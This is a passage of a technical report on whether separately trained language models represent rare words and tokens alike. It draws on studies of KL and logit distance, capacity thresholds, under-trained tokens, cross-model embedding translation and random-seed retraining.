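The argument is weakest where it treats training as averaging, because a neural network does not average separate readings for each word. It can represent "demurrage" partly through what it learned about payment and delay from other words, and one good definition may help more than a hundred passing mentions. The noise could therefore be much smaller than the formula implies for a rare word that some page explains well. Bias also does not shrink with frequency, so once a word is common enough, more occurrences should hardly improve agreement.

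### What the training objective leaves free

Training rewards a language model for good predictions, not for any particular arrangement of its representations. In its final layer, the model has a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token, and the probability of $y$ is proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. Earlier researchers proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their final representations differ only by a linear transformation, provided each model's vectors use every dimension of its space.

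Separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two models' distributions doesn't guarantee similar representations. The divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation can match one model's representations to the other's.

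In their proof, Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that make nearly the same predictions but arrange their representations differently. The first model sorts pictures into kinds and gives each kind a vector of the same length, with the pictures of that kind clustered around it. The second uses the same vectors but shuffles which kind gets which, and each cluster moves with its vector. Trucks might lie between cars and ships in one model, and between cars and horses in the other. Lengthening the vectors in both models makes each nearly certain of the right answer, so their predictions differ only on kinds with almost no probability. When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the divergence between the models' predictions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a linear similarity score that can reach 1 never rose above 0.001.

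They saw similar shuffling in two real classifiers trained separately on the same small photographs. The classifiers had nearly equal losses on new photographs but placed trucks differently, as in the example, and their representations had a linear similarity of only 0.55. However, each representation had only two numbers, which leaves little room for ten kinds of object, and the divergence between the models was about 1.1. The experiment shows that shuffling happens, but not that it happens between models with almost identical outputs.

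The divergence between two models can be small even when their probabilities for a rare word differ by a factor of ten. In the earlier example, a rare next word has a probability of 0.001 in one model and 0.0001 in the other. That word contributes $0.001 \times \ln 10 = 0.0023$ to the divergence, and the other words, which are slightly more probable in the second model, reduce the total to 0.0014 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural).

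A measure that guarantees similar representations has to treat improbable answers differently. Nielsen and colleagues constructed one from the variation in log-probabilities, giving every label equal weight, however improbable. A follow-up paper by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure called the logit distance. A logit is the score a model gives an answer before converting it into a probability. The logit distance centres each model's logits on zero, then adds up the squared differences between the two models' logits. The table compares this distance with KL divergence for a large vocabulary.

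| Probabilities for one word | KL divergence | Squared logit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.020 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 and 0.0001 | 0.0014 | 5.3 |

By logit distance, the disagreement about the rare word is about 32 times as large as the disagreement about the common one.

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if both models give every answer a probability of at least $\tau$, but Nielsen and colleagues show that the limit is very loose:

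$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/100,000, so the multiplier is at least 53 million. Even a divergence of 0.001 would then allow a squared logit distance of 53,000.

They also tested what this means for concepts. They trained a "teacher" model to recognise the species of birds in pictures and attributes such as crest colour, then trained "student" models to copy only its species output. Students that copied it by minimising KL divergence named the species well, but a simple classifier using their representations identified the attributes barely better than chance. When students copied the logits with a related objective, the classifier came within 17 percentage points of its accuracy on the teacher. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers even though a concept is easy to read from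 only one model's representations.

These theorems concern improbable outputs, not rare inputs. The two differ because a word that is improbable in most sentences can be very likely in a charter contract. A similar argument applies to rare inputs, because training also averages over inputs. If two models differ by 5 nats on a kind of sentence that makes up one millionth of the text, this adds only 0.000005 nats to their average divergence.

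The theorems also show only that models can differ, not that they usually do. On artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks had more similar representations across training runs, so training may tend to produce similar representations even when the objective does not require them. The theorems cover only the final layer, and they require the two models to have the same vocabulary size and equally long vectors, which may not be true of the exporter's and shipowner's models. The penalty for misjudging a rare word is also small but not zero, since each time the word occurs, the model that gave it a probability of 0.0001 loses 2.3 nats more than the other. With unlimited training and capacity, that penalty would eventually correct the error.

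### Limited capacity

Real models do not have unlimited capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare training to packing a knapsack: a model lowers its overall loss most by storing whatever is worth most per unit of space. Suppose that its loss on general web text falls with its capacity $M$ as $C + A M^{-\alpha}$. One more unit of capacity then lowers that loss by $\alpha A M^{-\alpha-1}$. If the model uses the unit to store a fact instead, the benefit is proportional to the fact's frequency. A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds a threshold

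$$f_{\text{thres}} \sim \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

The threshold applies to the fact's share of the text, not to the total number of times it appears. Gu and colleagues tested this by training models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text, then asking them to complete details such as a person's birthplace. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, the accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) remained near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Its accuracy began to improve steadily at shares above 30%.

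A larger model learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. Discarding half of them while keeping the biographies' share of the training text the same raised accuracy to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. When 62.5% of the biographies were kept, accuracy was near zero.

In another experiment, some biographies appeared more often than others. The minimum frequency needed to learn a fact fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Three families of released models showed a similar trend on questions about real entities, with Wikipedia page views used as a stand-in for frequency.

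Suppose one model learns every fact that makes up at least one billionth of its training text, and a model ten times larger learns every fact that makes up at least one 14-billionth. Both models learn the facts above the higher threshold, and neither learns those below the lower one. Only the larger model gets the facts in between right, so disagreement caused by capacity should be most predictable there. Below the lower threshold, agreement depends on what each model answers when it hasn't learned the fact.

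The theory assumes random facts that nothing else in the text helps to predict, like an invented person's birthplace. The meaning of "demurrage" isn't random in this way, since related terms provide clues. Gu and colleagues also expect less abrupt transitions in real text, where facts differ in difficulty. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, a language model with public training data, the chance of recalling a fact rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Many different thresholds could together produce this gradual rise. The controlled experiments also stopped at 6.9 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest current models, whose thresholds should be much lower.

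Frequency also affects how a model represents facts. For some relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, a single linear transformation can convert the model's representation of each country into a good approximation of its representation of that country's largest city. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a transformation reflects the model's processing. They used it to edit the representation of a subject, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, and counted how often the edit worked.

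The success rate rose with the average number of times a relation's subjects and answers occurred together, with a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo's 7-billion-parameter version. It exceeded 90% once that average passed about 1,000 in this model, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in a smaller OLMo. It made little difference when in training the occurrences came. If two models have this kind of structure only for frequent relations, their representations may be harder to match for rare ones.

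But a model can answer correctly about rare facts without linear structure. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. Edits based on linear structure worked in only 44% of cases. Two models could therefore both give the right answer about a rare item while a comparison based on linear structure showed little similarity between them. The frequency thresholds come from only three models. Merullo and colleagues also did not vary the frequencies experimentally, so the link between frequency and linear structure may partly reflect other differences between relations.

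### Agreement without understanding

The noise argument assumed that the two models' errors are independent. Companies that collect the same web pages, however, get the same four passages in which "demurrage" occurs near "laytime". The resulting estimate may be far from the truth, but it is the same for both models. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the expected similarity becomes

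$$\frac{1+\rho\,\sigma^2/n}{1+\sigma^2/n}$$

For the word seen 100 times, similarity rises from 0.50 with independent errors to 0.75 when $\rho$ is 0.5, and to 1 when the errors are identical, even though the noise is still as large as the signal. Errors reduce agreement only when they differ between the models, for example because of different text or random choices in training.

Limited capacity can have the same effect. Two models of similar size that train on similar text should fail to learn many of the same facts. If neither has learned what "demurrage" means in a charter, both may use the more common meaning from container shipping. The theory allows for such shared errors, but experiments are needed to show whether they occur in practice.

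The evidence of shared gaps is clearer for tokens. Developers build a language model's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often from different text, so some tokens in its vocabulary hardly ever occur in the training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched many models for such under-trained tokens and confirmed that they typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 are independent models, but both use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the token "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in both.

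These tokens also tend to cluster together. After each prediction, training moves the output vector of the correct token towards the model's current representation $f(x)$, and moves the vector of every other token $y$ away from it, by an amount proportional to the token's probability $q(y\,|\,x)$:

$$\Delta g(y) \propto -\,q(y\,|\,x)\,f(x)$$

A token that is never the correct next token receives only these pushes. All such tokens are pushed away from the same representations, so their vectors end up pointing in similar directions, whatever the tokens mean. Land and Bartolo used this effect to find such tokens by measuring each token's distance from tokens known to be unused. In OLMo, this distance tracked how often tokens occurred in training across the whole range of frequencies, not only among tokens that almost never occurred.

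*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) describes how this clustering developed during the training of a small language model on Wikipedia text. The rarest fifth of the model's tokens separated from the rest first, and then the more frequent ones began to bunch together too. *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that tokens of similar frequency still occupy the same region in a later kind of model, and that the vectors of rare tokens carry little meaning.

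Under-trained tokens can get a perfect alignment score by clustering together. Suppose a gallery contains 11 such tokens among thousands of common ones, and the 11 lie close together in both models. The ten nearest neighbours of each are then the other ten, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score is 1, although neither model has learned anything about them. If the gallery contains 1,001 such tokens, arranged randomly within the cluster, the expected score is 0.01. CKA could be high in either case if the cluster lies far from everything else, as "jellyfish" did in the toy example.

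This effect is weaker for most rare words than for rare tokens. The fragments of "demurrage", for example, occur in many other words, so their vectors are well trained, and later layers can combine them with the surrounding text. The effect is most likely to mislead in tests that compare single-token vectors directly, where the rarest tokens may score high only because they all lack training.

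## Agreement between released models by word frequency

Bangachev and colleagues, who proposed the signal-and-noise account, also ran the most direct test of whether frequency matters. They sorted English words by frequency and measured how well pairs of released models agreed about them. Agreement fell as the words became less frequent. But the least frequent words they tested are still everyday vocabulary, so any estimate for a word like "demurrage" must rely on extrapolation or less direct evidence.

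### The word-frequency experiment

Bangachev and colleagues took the most frequent English words from wordfreq, a software library of word frequencies, and gave each word to the models on its own. They chose single words because a word's frequency is easy to measure, whereas a photograph or caption has no obvious frequency.

The researchers used six language models, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and six text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. Language models don't produce a single vector for a whole text, so the researchers averaged the middle-layer vectors over each word's tokens. They fixed the layer in advance, so they could not inflate the scores by picking the layer that gave the best result.

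They then moved a 500-word window down the frequency list in steps of 250 (words 1 to 500, 251 to 750, and so on). In each window they calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$. A word's neighbours could come only from the same window, so they were all of similar rank. Random lists of ten neighbours would give a score of about 0.02.

If the noise argument is right, the score should fall linearly as $1/\sqrt{f}$ rises, where $f$ is the word's share of running text. The experiment covers values of $1/\sqrt{f}$ from about 25, for a word that appears once in every 625 words, to about 150, for a word that appears once in every 22,500.

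Bangachev and colleagues fitted a line for each pair of a language model and an embedding model. They report that the slopes were negative and the lines consistently fitted well. They also compared language models with each other and embedding models with each other. They show the slopes as colours, not numbers, but the ends of the colour scales roughly indicate the steepest slope for each kind of pair. The last column multiplies that slope by the distance from 25 to 150.

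| Models compared | Range of scores | Steepest slope, roughly | Largest fall, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model and embedding model | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.00075 | 0.09 |
| Two language models | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.0015 | 0.19 |
| Two embedding models | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

A fall of 0.09 means that the models agree on about one fewer of a word's ten neighbours.

For pairs of language models, the case relevant to the exporter, Bangachev and colleagues describe the trend as somewhat weaker than for a language model paired with an embedding model, though still strong on the neighbour score. The colour scale for these pairs extends further, so agreement probably drops steeply for some and only slightly for others.

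Most other scores, including CKA, showed the same trend between language models and embedding models. The exception was a score that compares only the ten largest directions of variation in each model.

### How rare the rare words were

A word that appears once in every 22,500 words occurs about 44 times per million. Its Zipf value is 4.6, which is high frequency according to the University of Nottingham's guide. By the simple rule used for the earlier table of word ranks, it would be about the 1,900th most common word. The experiment therefore compares extremely common words with fairly common ones.

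These words also appeared many times in the models' training data. Bangachev and colleagues list about 9 trillion training tokens for the Llama models. A word that occurs 44 times per million would appear about 400 million times in that much text, or somewhat less often if much of it is computer code or in other languages. Scarce data is therefore a doubtful explanation for the trend, at least between two language models. After 400 million occurrences, the formula from the noise argument gives a similarity as low as 0.9 between two models' representations only if the noise in a single passage is more than 6,000 times as long as the signal. Some of the embedding models had far less training data. Nomic's version 1.5, for example, had about 60 billion tokens, in which the same word would appear fewer than 3 million times.

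The fitted line can't continue far into the tail. Suppose that a pair of models has a score of 0.35 at the frequent end and loses 0.00075 for each unit of $1/\sqrt{f}$. The line reaches the chance level of 0.02 when $1/\sqrt{f}$ is 465, which corresponds to 4.6 occurrences per million words. A word that frequent would rank about 18,000th by the simple rule, and most words in the dictionary are rarer. For a word that occurs once in ten million words, the line predicts a score of about −2, which is impossible. Either agreement falls to chance among words that many adults know, or the decline slows down beyond the range of the experiment. The second seems more likely, because a model can work out much of an uncommon word's meaning from its parts and from related words.

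### Other explanations for the trend

Less frequent words tend to consist of more tokens, and averaging over several tokens might make representations less alike. To rule this out, Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment using only words that are a single token in every model. They also repeated it separately for nouns, verbs and adjectives, because many of the most frequent English words are function words like "the" and "of". In both tests, agreement was still lower for less frequent words.

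Even with these controls, the range of word frequencies differs between windows. By the simple rule, the most frequent word in the first window is 500 times as frequent as the least frequent one. In a window of words 1,501 to 2,000, the ratio is 1.3. This could matter because some models arrange words partly by frequency. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) examined 40 German nouns in five models. In four of the models, words of similar frequency tended to lie slightly closer together, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.19. If two models both have this tendency, they will agree more in the first window than in later ones, even if they represent the meanings of all the words equally well.

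Iaia and colleagues mainly studied concreteness, how far a word refers to something people can see or touch. They asked 40 people to pick the odd one out from sets of three nouns, and compared the resulting pattern of similarities with those in the models. The match between people and models depended substantially on concreteness and not on word frequency. This suggests that a window with a good mix of concrete and abstract words might get a higher score than a more uniform window, whatever the words' frequency, though it does not show what makes two models agree with each other. Bangachev and colleagues did not control for concreteness.

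The straight line also depends heavily on the first window. By the simple rule, that window would have a $1/\sqrt{f}$ value of about 30, the second about 74, and the rest between about 90 and 155. There would be fewer than ten windows, and each shares half its words with the next. The data are therefore good evidence that agreement is lower for less frequent words in this range, but weaker evidence that it follows a square-root law.

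### From single words to contracts

The experiment differs from the exporter's situation in several ways, including model size. Its largest models had 4 billion parameters, whereas Bangachev and colleagues put current leading models at more than a trillion. Within a model family, the larger model's agreement with other models typically depended more on word frequency than the smaller model's did. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that a larger model has less bias of its own, so noise accounts for more of its remaining differences from other models. However, Gu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies imply that larger models learn rarer facts. Neither result shows whether the gap in agreement between common and uncommon words is larger or smaller in the models that companies now use as agents.

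The experiment also gave the models each word without any context. An agent processing a charter contract would have at least the rest of the clause, which might make it clear that "demurrage" is money owed for a delay. Context could make two models' representations more alike, but it could also raise the score only because both models receive the same surrounding words.

Restricting neighbours to the same frequency window can exclude the words that best explain an uncommon word, because they are often more common than it is. For example, a window of words as rare as "demurrage" would leave out "fee" and "delay", and might contain no other words related to shipping. The neighbour lists would then contain only loosely related words, and two models could easily differ on these even if they agreed about the meaning of "demurrage". Comparing each word with the whole vocabulary would avoid this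 but bring back the problem of unequal competitors.

When Bangachev and colleagues compared two language models or two embedding models, they left out pairs from the same family. Models in the same family are often trained on similar data, or one is trained to imitate another, so their errors are likely to be correlated. Excluding these pairs is sensible for a test of the noise account, but two agents in a negotiation may well be built on related models, and the results provide little evidence about how agreement between such models changes with word frequency.

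### Matching word vectors across languages

Researchers had similar problems with an older kind of model that gives each word the same vector in every context. They also compared lists of ten nearest neighbours, and *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages* (2020) defines a word's stability as the overlap between its lists.

The early results on frequency were mixed. *Deconstructing Word Embeddings* (2019) describes tests on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, in which frequent words tended to be more stable than infrequent ones. However, *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that words of medium frequency varied enormously in stability, so other factors must also matter. *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings* (2019) says that earlier studies concluded frequency was not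 a major factor, but it adds that most of the factors those studies identified, such as training text size and part of speech, are related to frequency.

Tests of automatic translation included much rarer words. Researchers train one set of word vectors on text in one language and another set on text in a second language. They then use a list of known translations to find a rotation that aligns the first set with the second. To translate a new word, they rotate its vector and find the nearest word in the other language. This can work only if the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly, so its accuracy is a rough measure of agreement between separately trained models.

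Czarnowska, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget the Long Tail!*, suspected that the published accuracy figures were too optimistic because most of the words in a widely used set of test dictionaries were among the 10,000 most frequent in their language. They built 40 larger dictionaries for pairs of Slavic and pairs of Romance languages, including many rare words and rare forms of common words, and grouped the test words by frequency. Accuracy fell sharply with rarity in all the language pairs. From Catalan to Portuguese, the method found the right word 83% of the time for the 10,000 most frequent words, but only 40% of the time for words ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

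Accuracy fell by half even though the vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the sequences of letters in it. A rare word's vector can therefore benefit from more common words that share some of its parts, much as a language model can use the fragments of "demurrage".

Part of the fall is due to grammar. Many rare words in these languages are uncommon forms of common verbs, and the method often chose the wrong form. From French to Spanish, it was right for 51% of infinitives but only 35% of third-person plural future forms. Czarnowska and colleagues also compared words whose most common form ranked in the top 20,000 with words whose most common form ranked below 60,000. For the same grammatical form, accuracy was still generally lower for the less common words.

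These figures probably exaggerate how much two English language models disagree about rare words. The Catalan and Portuguese vectors came from different texts, while companies that train models on English web pages use many of the same pages. The researchers also fitted the rotation using only the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, so it may work less well for rarer words. A translation counts as correct only if it is the nearest word in the whole vocabulary, which is a stricter test than sharing a few neighbours. Still, the figures cover words far rarer than any in Bangachev and colleagues' experiment, and they suggest the same conclusion.

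### Translating between models without paired texts

Some more recent results seem to point the other way. Translation between word vectors usually starts from a list of known word pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that vectors can be translated between two text-embedding models without any matching pairs. Its system, vec2vec, learns from a million passages encoded by one model and a million different passages encoded by the other. Because the two sets share no passages, vec2vec can work only if the models arrange their vectors in similar ways.

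The system converts each model's vectors into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. During training it has to meet several conditions:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should be unable to do so.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model should come out unchanged, and so should one that goes to the other model and back.
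- Passages that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

In one pair of models, removing any of the components the researchers tested made the system fail almost completely. Training is also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

To test a translation, Jha and colleagues compared it with the other model's vectors for 8,192 passages and checked whether the correct passage was the closest. They had trained the translator only on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia, and they tested it on new passages from the same collection, on tweets and on hospital records full of medical jargon. The table gives the share of passages for which the correct match came first in the 14 translations between models built on different underlying networks. Three of the five models share the same type of network,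 and their vectors for the Wikipedia material match almost perfectly without any translation.

| Test material | Candidates | Middle result of the 14 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia questions and answers | 8,192 | 0.98 | 0.82 and 1.00 |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.96 | 0.53 and 1.00 |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 0.125 | 0.01 and 0.60 |

The Wikipedia results are strong evidence that embedding models have a common structure. Translation works far less well on hospital records than on familiar text. A typical translation identifies the right record only one time in eight, compared with one time in 8,192 by chance.

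Jha and colleagues put more weight on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions are identical. It hardly changed between Wikipedia text and hospital records. For translations from the model GTR to the model E5, the cosine similarity between translations and their targets averaged 0.83 on Wikipedia text and 0.82 on hospital records, while the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%.

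The same study also tested an older method that matches two sets of vectors by their overall shape. It failed for these two models. On average, the correct Wikipedia passage ranked 3,888th out of 8,192, close to the middle position expected from random guessing. Yet the method's average cosine similarity was 0.83. Even unrelated passages evidently have very similar directions in E5's space, which is why the cosine stayed so high. A cosine of 0.82 is therefore hardly any evidence that a translation is right. Nobody can tell whether the 0.9 that reassured someone at the exporter's firm is better evidence without checking how unrelated sentences score.

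The translations keep some information about the records' general subject. From GTR to E5, the correct hospital record ranked about 1,414th on average, compared with 4,096th expected by chance. For most other pairs, the average rank was between 17th and 361st. Hospital records also resemble one another, so choosing the right one may require finer distinctions than choosing the right answer from Wikipedia, and the drop in accuracy can't all be attributed to rare terms.

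Jha and colleagues also tested whether a translated record still reveals the patient's illnesses. They encoded 2,673 disease descriptions with the target model, picked the ten closest to each translated record, and counted a success if at least one applied to the patient. For the 14 translations between different types of network, the median success rate was 0.19, compared with 0.09 for the untranslated vectors. When the records and descriptions came from the same model, the rate ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. The translations preserved some medical meaning but lost most of what a single model could recover.

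Few of the disease names occurred in the translator's training data, and one, "alveolar periostitis", never did. Jha and colleagues argue that vec2vec preserves the meaning of such terms, and take this as evidence that the shared space is universal. The result gives their argument some support, because a translator that had only memorised the positions of familiar topics could not handle new ones. But a term missing from the translator's data may still have appeared in the much larger training sets of the two embedding models. A record also counts as correct if just one disease out of ten is correct, so the translation can succeed on a common illness while losing the rare one. To test whether models agree less on rare diseases, researchers would have to score each disease separately and sort the results by how often its name occurs in the models' own training text.

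## Agreement between copies of a model trained from different random seeds

Two released models usually differ in their training text, design and size, and any of these differences could make them disagree about rare words. Researchers can remove these differences by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training text. If the resulting copies agree less about rare words than about common ones, chance alone can produce a gap. High agreement would be harder to interpret, because the copies could all have learned the same mistake from the same text.

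Most of these studies use Pythia, a family of open language models. To make them possible, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new copies of each of the five smallest versions in *PolyPythias*. With the originals, that made ten copies at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each copy was trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents.

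The copies' answers to multiple-choice questions were compared using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two copies agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the copies were still poor at the task. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there.

### Four phases of training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed this pattern more closely, using five of the ten copies at each size. They took 4,662 tokens of text from the part of the Pile reserved for testing. At each position they compared the probabilities that two copies gave to every possible next token. Their measure of agreement is the negative KL divergence, averaged over pairs of copies:

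$$\mathrm{conv}(s) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,s)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot\,|\,s)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of the two copies. The measure is zero when the copies agree perfectly and becomes more negative as they disagree more. Agreement went through four phases.

| Training steps | How the copies predict | Agreement |
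|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | nearly the same probability for every token | hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | by how common each token is, whatever the context | rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | they begin to use the context | falls sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | they make better use of distant context | rises slowly, depending on size |

The first three phases take up less than 2% of training. In the second, all the copies learn the same token frequencies from the same text, so their predictions become very similar. In the third, they start to use context, and each does so differently. The fourth phase begins around the time induction heads form. These parts of the network find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but their evidence is only that the two changes coincide.

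Larger models reconverged faster in the last phase. In the smallest ones, agreement mostly levelled off. Fehlauer and colleagues describe the smallest models' final agreement as close to its starting value in the preprint, but as higher in the conference version. In both, they conclude that these models never reach a shared solution.

The result for the largest model size probably understates agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two of the ten 410-million-parameter copies as outliers, with sudden jumps in their training loss. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of these outliers in their five copies, so it appears in four of the ten possible pairs.

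Fehlauer and colleagues saw broadly the same phases when the copies had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They also examined retrained copies of BERT, which predicts missing words in a sentence instead of the next word. Those copies had no saved versions from the first 20,000 training steps, but the later results were consistent with a fall in agreement followed by a slow rise.

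### How copies can improve and still drift apart

The copies kept getting better at predicting real text throughout the phase in which they became less alike. To see how both can happen, suppose that only three continuations are possible after the words "the hirer must pay".

| | "freight" | "demurrage" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Both copies, early in training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
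| Copy 1, later | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Copy 2, later | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Early in training, both copies give "the" a high probability because it is a common word. They agree exactly, with zero divergence between them, but each diverges from the truth by 1.76. Later, both have learned that a shipping charge is likely, but they disagree about which charge. Each copy's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.17, while the divergence between the two has risen to 0.63.

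If the copies predicted perfectly, they would agree again, because there is only one true distribution. Their disagreement before then depends on how many ways a model can be partly right. The copies all learn the same overall token frequencies, but they can begin to use context in many different ways.

### Rare and frequent next tokens

To test for an effect of frequency, Fehlauer and colleagues grouped positions in the text by how common the actual next token was. Agreement changed similarly in all groups through the first two phases. In the third phase, it levelled off fairly high where the next token was common, but fell further where it was rare. By the end of training, the copies agreed less at positions followed by rare tokens than they had before training began.

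Untrained copies agree because they all give nearly equal probability to every possible output. Within each frequency group, the copies' predictions improved almost continuously during training. If they agree less than they did at the start, it is because they learned different things about these positions.

Copies also agreed more when the next word was a function word, such as "the" or "of", than when it was a noun, adjective or verb. In the 410-million-parameter models, agreement before nouns ended near or below its starting level, for both ordinary nouns and proper names.

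The test may not reach very rare tokens. The paper's main text describes counting token frequencies over the Pile's whole validation set, but an appendix describes counting them within the 4,662-token sample. If the appendix is right, a token that appeared once in the sample could count as infrequent, even though a token with a true frequency of one in 4,662 would have occurred about 64 million times during training.

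The test also compares the copies' predictions before a rare token appears, while the exporter's question is about how a model interprets "demurrage" after reading it. Fehlauer and colleagues sorted positions by the part of speech of the last token the copies had read, but they did not test whether copies diverge after a rare word.

### Rarity or difficulty

Rare tokens tend to appear where the next token is hard to predict. After "the ship arrived in", for example, many place names are possible, and most of them are rare. Copies might disagree there because many names are plausible, and the rarity of the actual next name might have no effect of its own.

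In the paper's examples, the copies agreed best when the next token was "ptions", the end of words like "exceptions". The divergence there was 0.013, compared with about 0.41 for a typical token. "ptions" is uncommon, but the letters before it leave few alternatives. "LEY", in capitals, was among the examples with the greatest disagreement, at 2.87.

Fehlauer and colleagues ran a regression that predicts agreement from several properties at once:

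$$\mathrm{conv} \approx \alpha\log(\text{frequency}) + \text{type of next word} + \text{type of previous word} + \text{model size}$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ was near zero at first, reached about 0.05 around step 256 and rose slightly afterwards. If the logarithm is natural, the divergence is about 0.23 lower for a token 100 times as frequent, which is more than half the typical value of 0.41. The effect of frequency is therefore not just the difference between nouns and function words. But the regression doesn't control for how predictable the next token was, so difficulty could still explain the effect.

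A separate analysis used surprisal to measure predictability. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the trained model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives 1 bit and a probability of 1/256 gives 8 bits. Copies agreed strongly when surprisal was very low, but agreement hardly varied from 1 bit to more than 8. If difficulty alone explained how much copies agree, one might expect agreement to keep falling as surprisal rose.

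Even so, the split between very predictable tokens and all others could produce a frequency gap. Suppose that the average divergence is 0.1 for very predictable tokens and 0.6 for the rest, whatever their frequency. If half of the frequent tokens but only a tenth of the rare ones are very predictable, the averages are

$$0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.6=0.35 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.6=0.55$$

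Rare tokens would then seem to cause disagreement even if they did not. Surprisal is also a rough measure of difficulty, because it depends on which token happened to come next. Entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible continuations, is a better measure. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, sorted positions by the entropy of a fixed reference model. In Pythia, disagreement between copies shrank more slowly with model size at high-entropy positions, so difficulty matters. Fehlauer and colleagues call the role of frequency dominant, but showing that would require comparing rare and frequent tokens in contexts of equal entropy.

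### Retrained word vectors

Researchers had already noticed that chance affects the older kind of word vectors. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* gives the example of "international" in three word2vec models, which learn vectors by predicting nearby words. The models were trained on the same New York Times arts reporting and differed only in their random starting points. On average, two of them shared only four of the word's ten nearest neighbours.

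The same study used a regression to predict the stability of 2,521 words from properties of the words, texts and training methods. The regression explained 30% of the variation in stability whether or not it included word frequency. Frequency alone explained less than 1%.

But the regression covered comparisons between different texts and methods as well as between retrained copies, and the larger differences between texts and methods could easily hide an effect of frequency. The words also had to occur in all seven collections of text, which excludes specialised vocabulary. How early a word first appeared in the training text was among the strongest predictors, and frequent words tend to appear early.

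In *Predicting Word Embeddings Variability*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2018) compared only retrained copies of word2vec, training five on each of three collections of about 100 million words: general British English, biology articles and articles on language processing. For each word, they measured what share of its 25 nearest neighbours changed from one copy to another. The average was 16% to 18%, but individual words ranged from zero to 68%.

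The least and the most frequent words both varied more than those in between. Frequent words such as "gene" and "protein" were unstable in the biology articles, as was "make" in general English. This is a problem for the simple noise argument, in which more occurrences always bring more agreement. Very common words often have several meanings or occur in many kinds of context, and Pierrejean and Tanguy found that both properties were associated with more variation.

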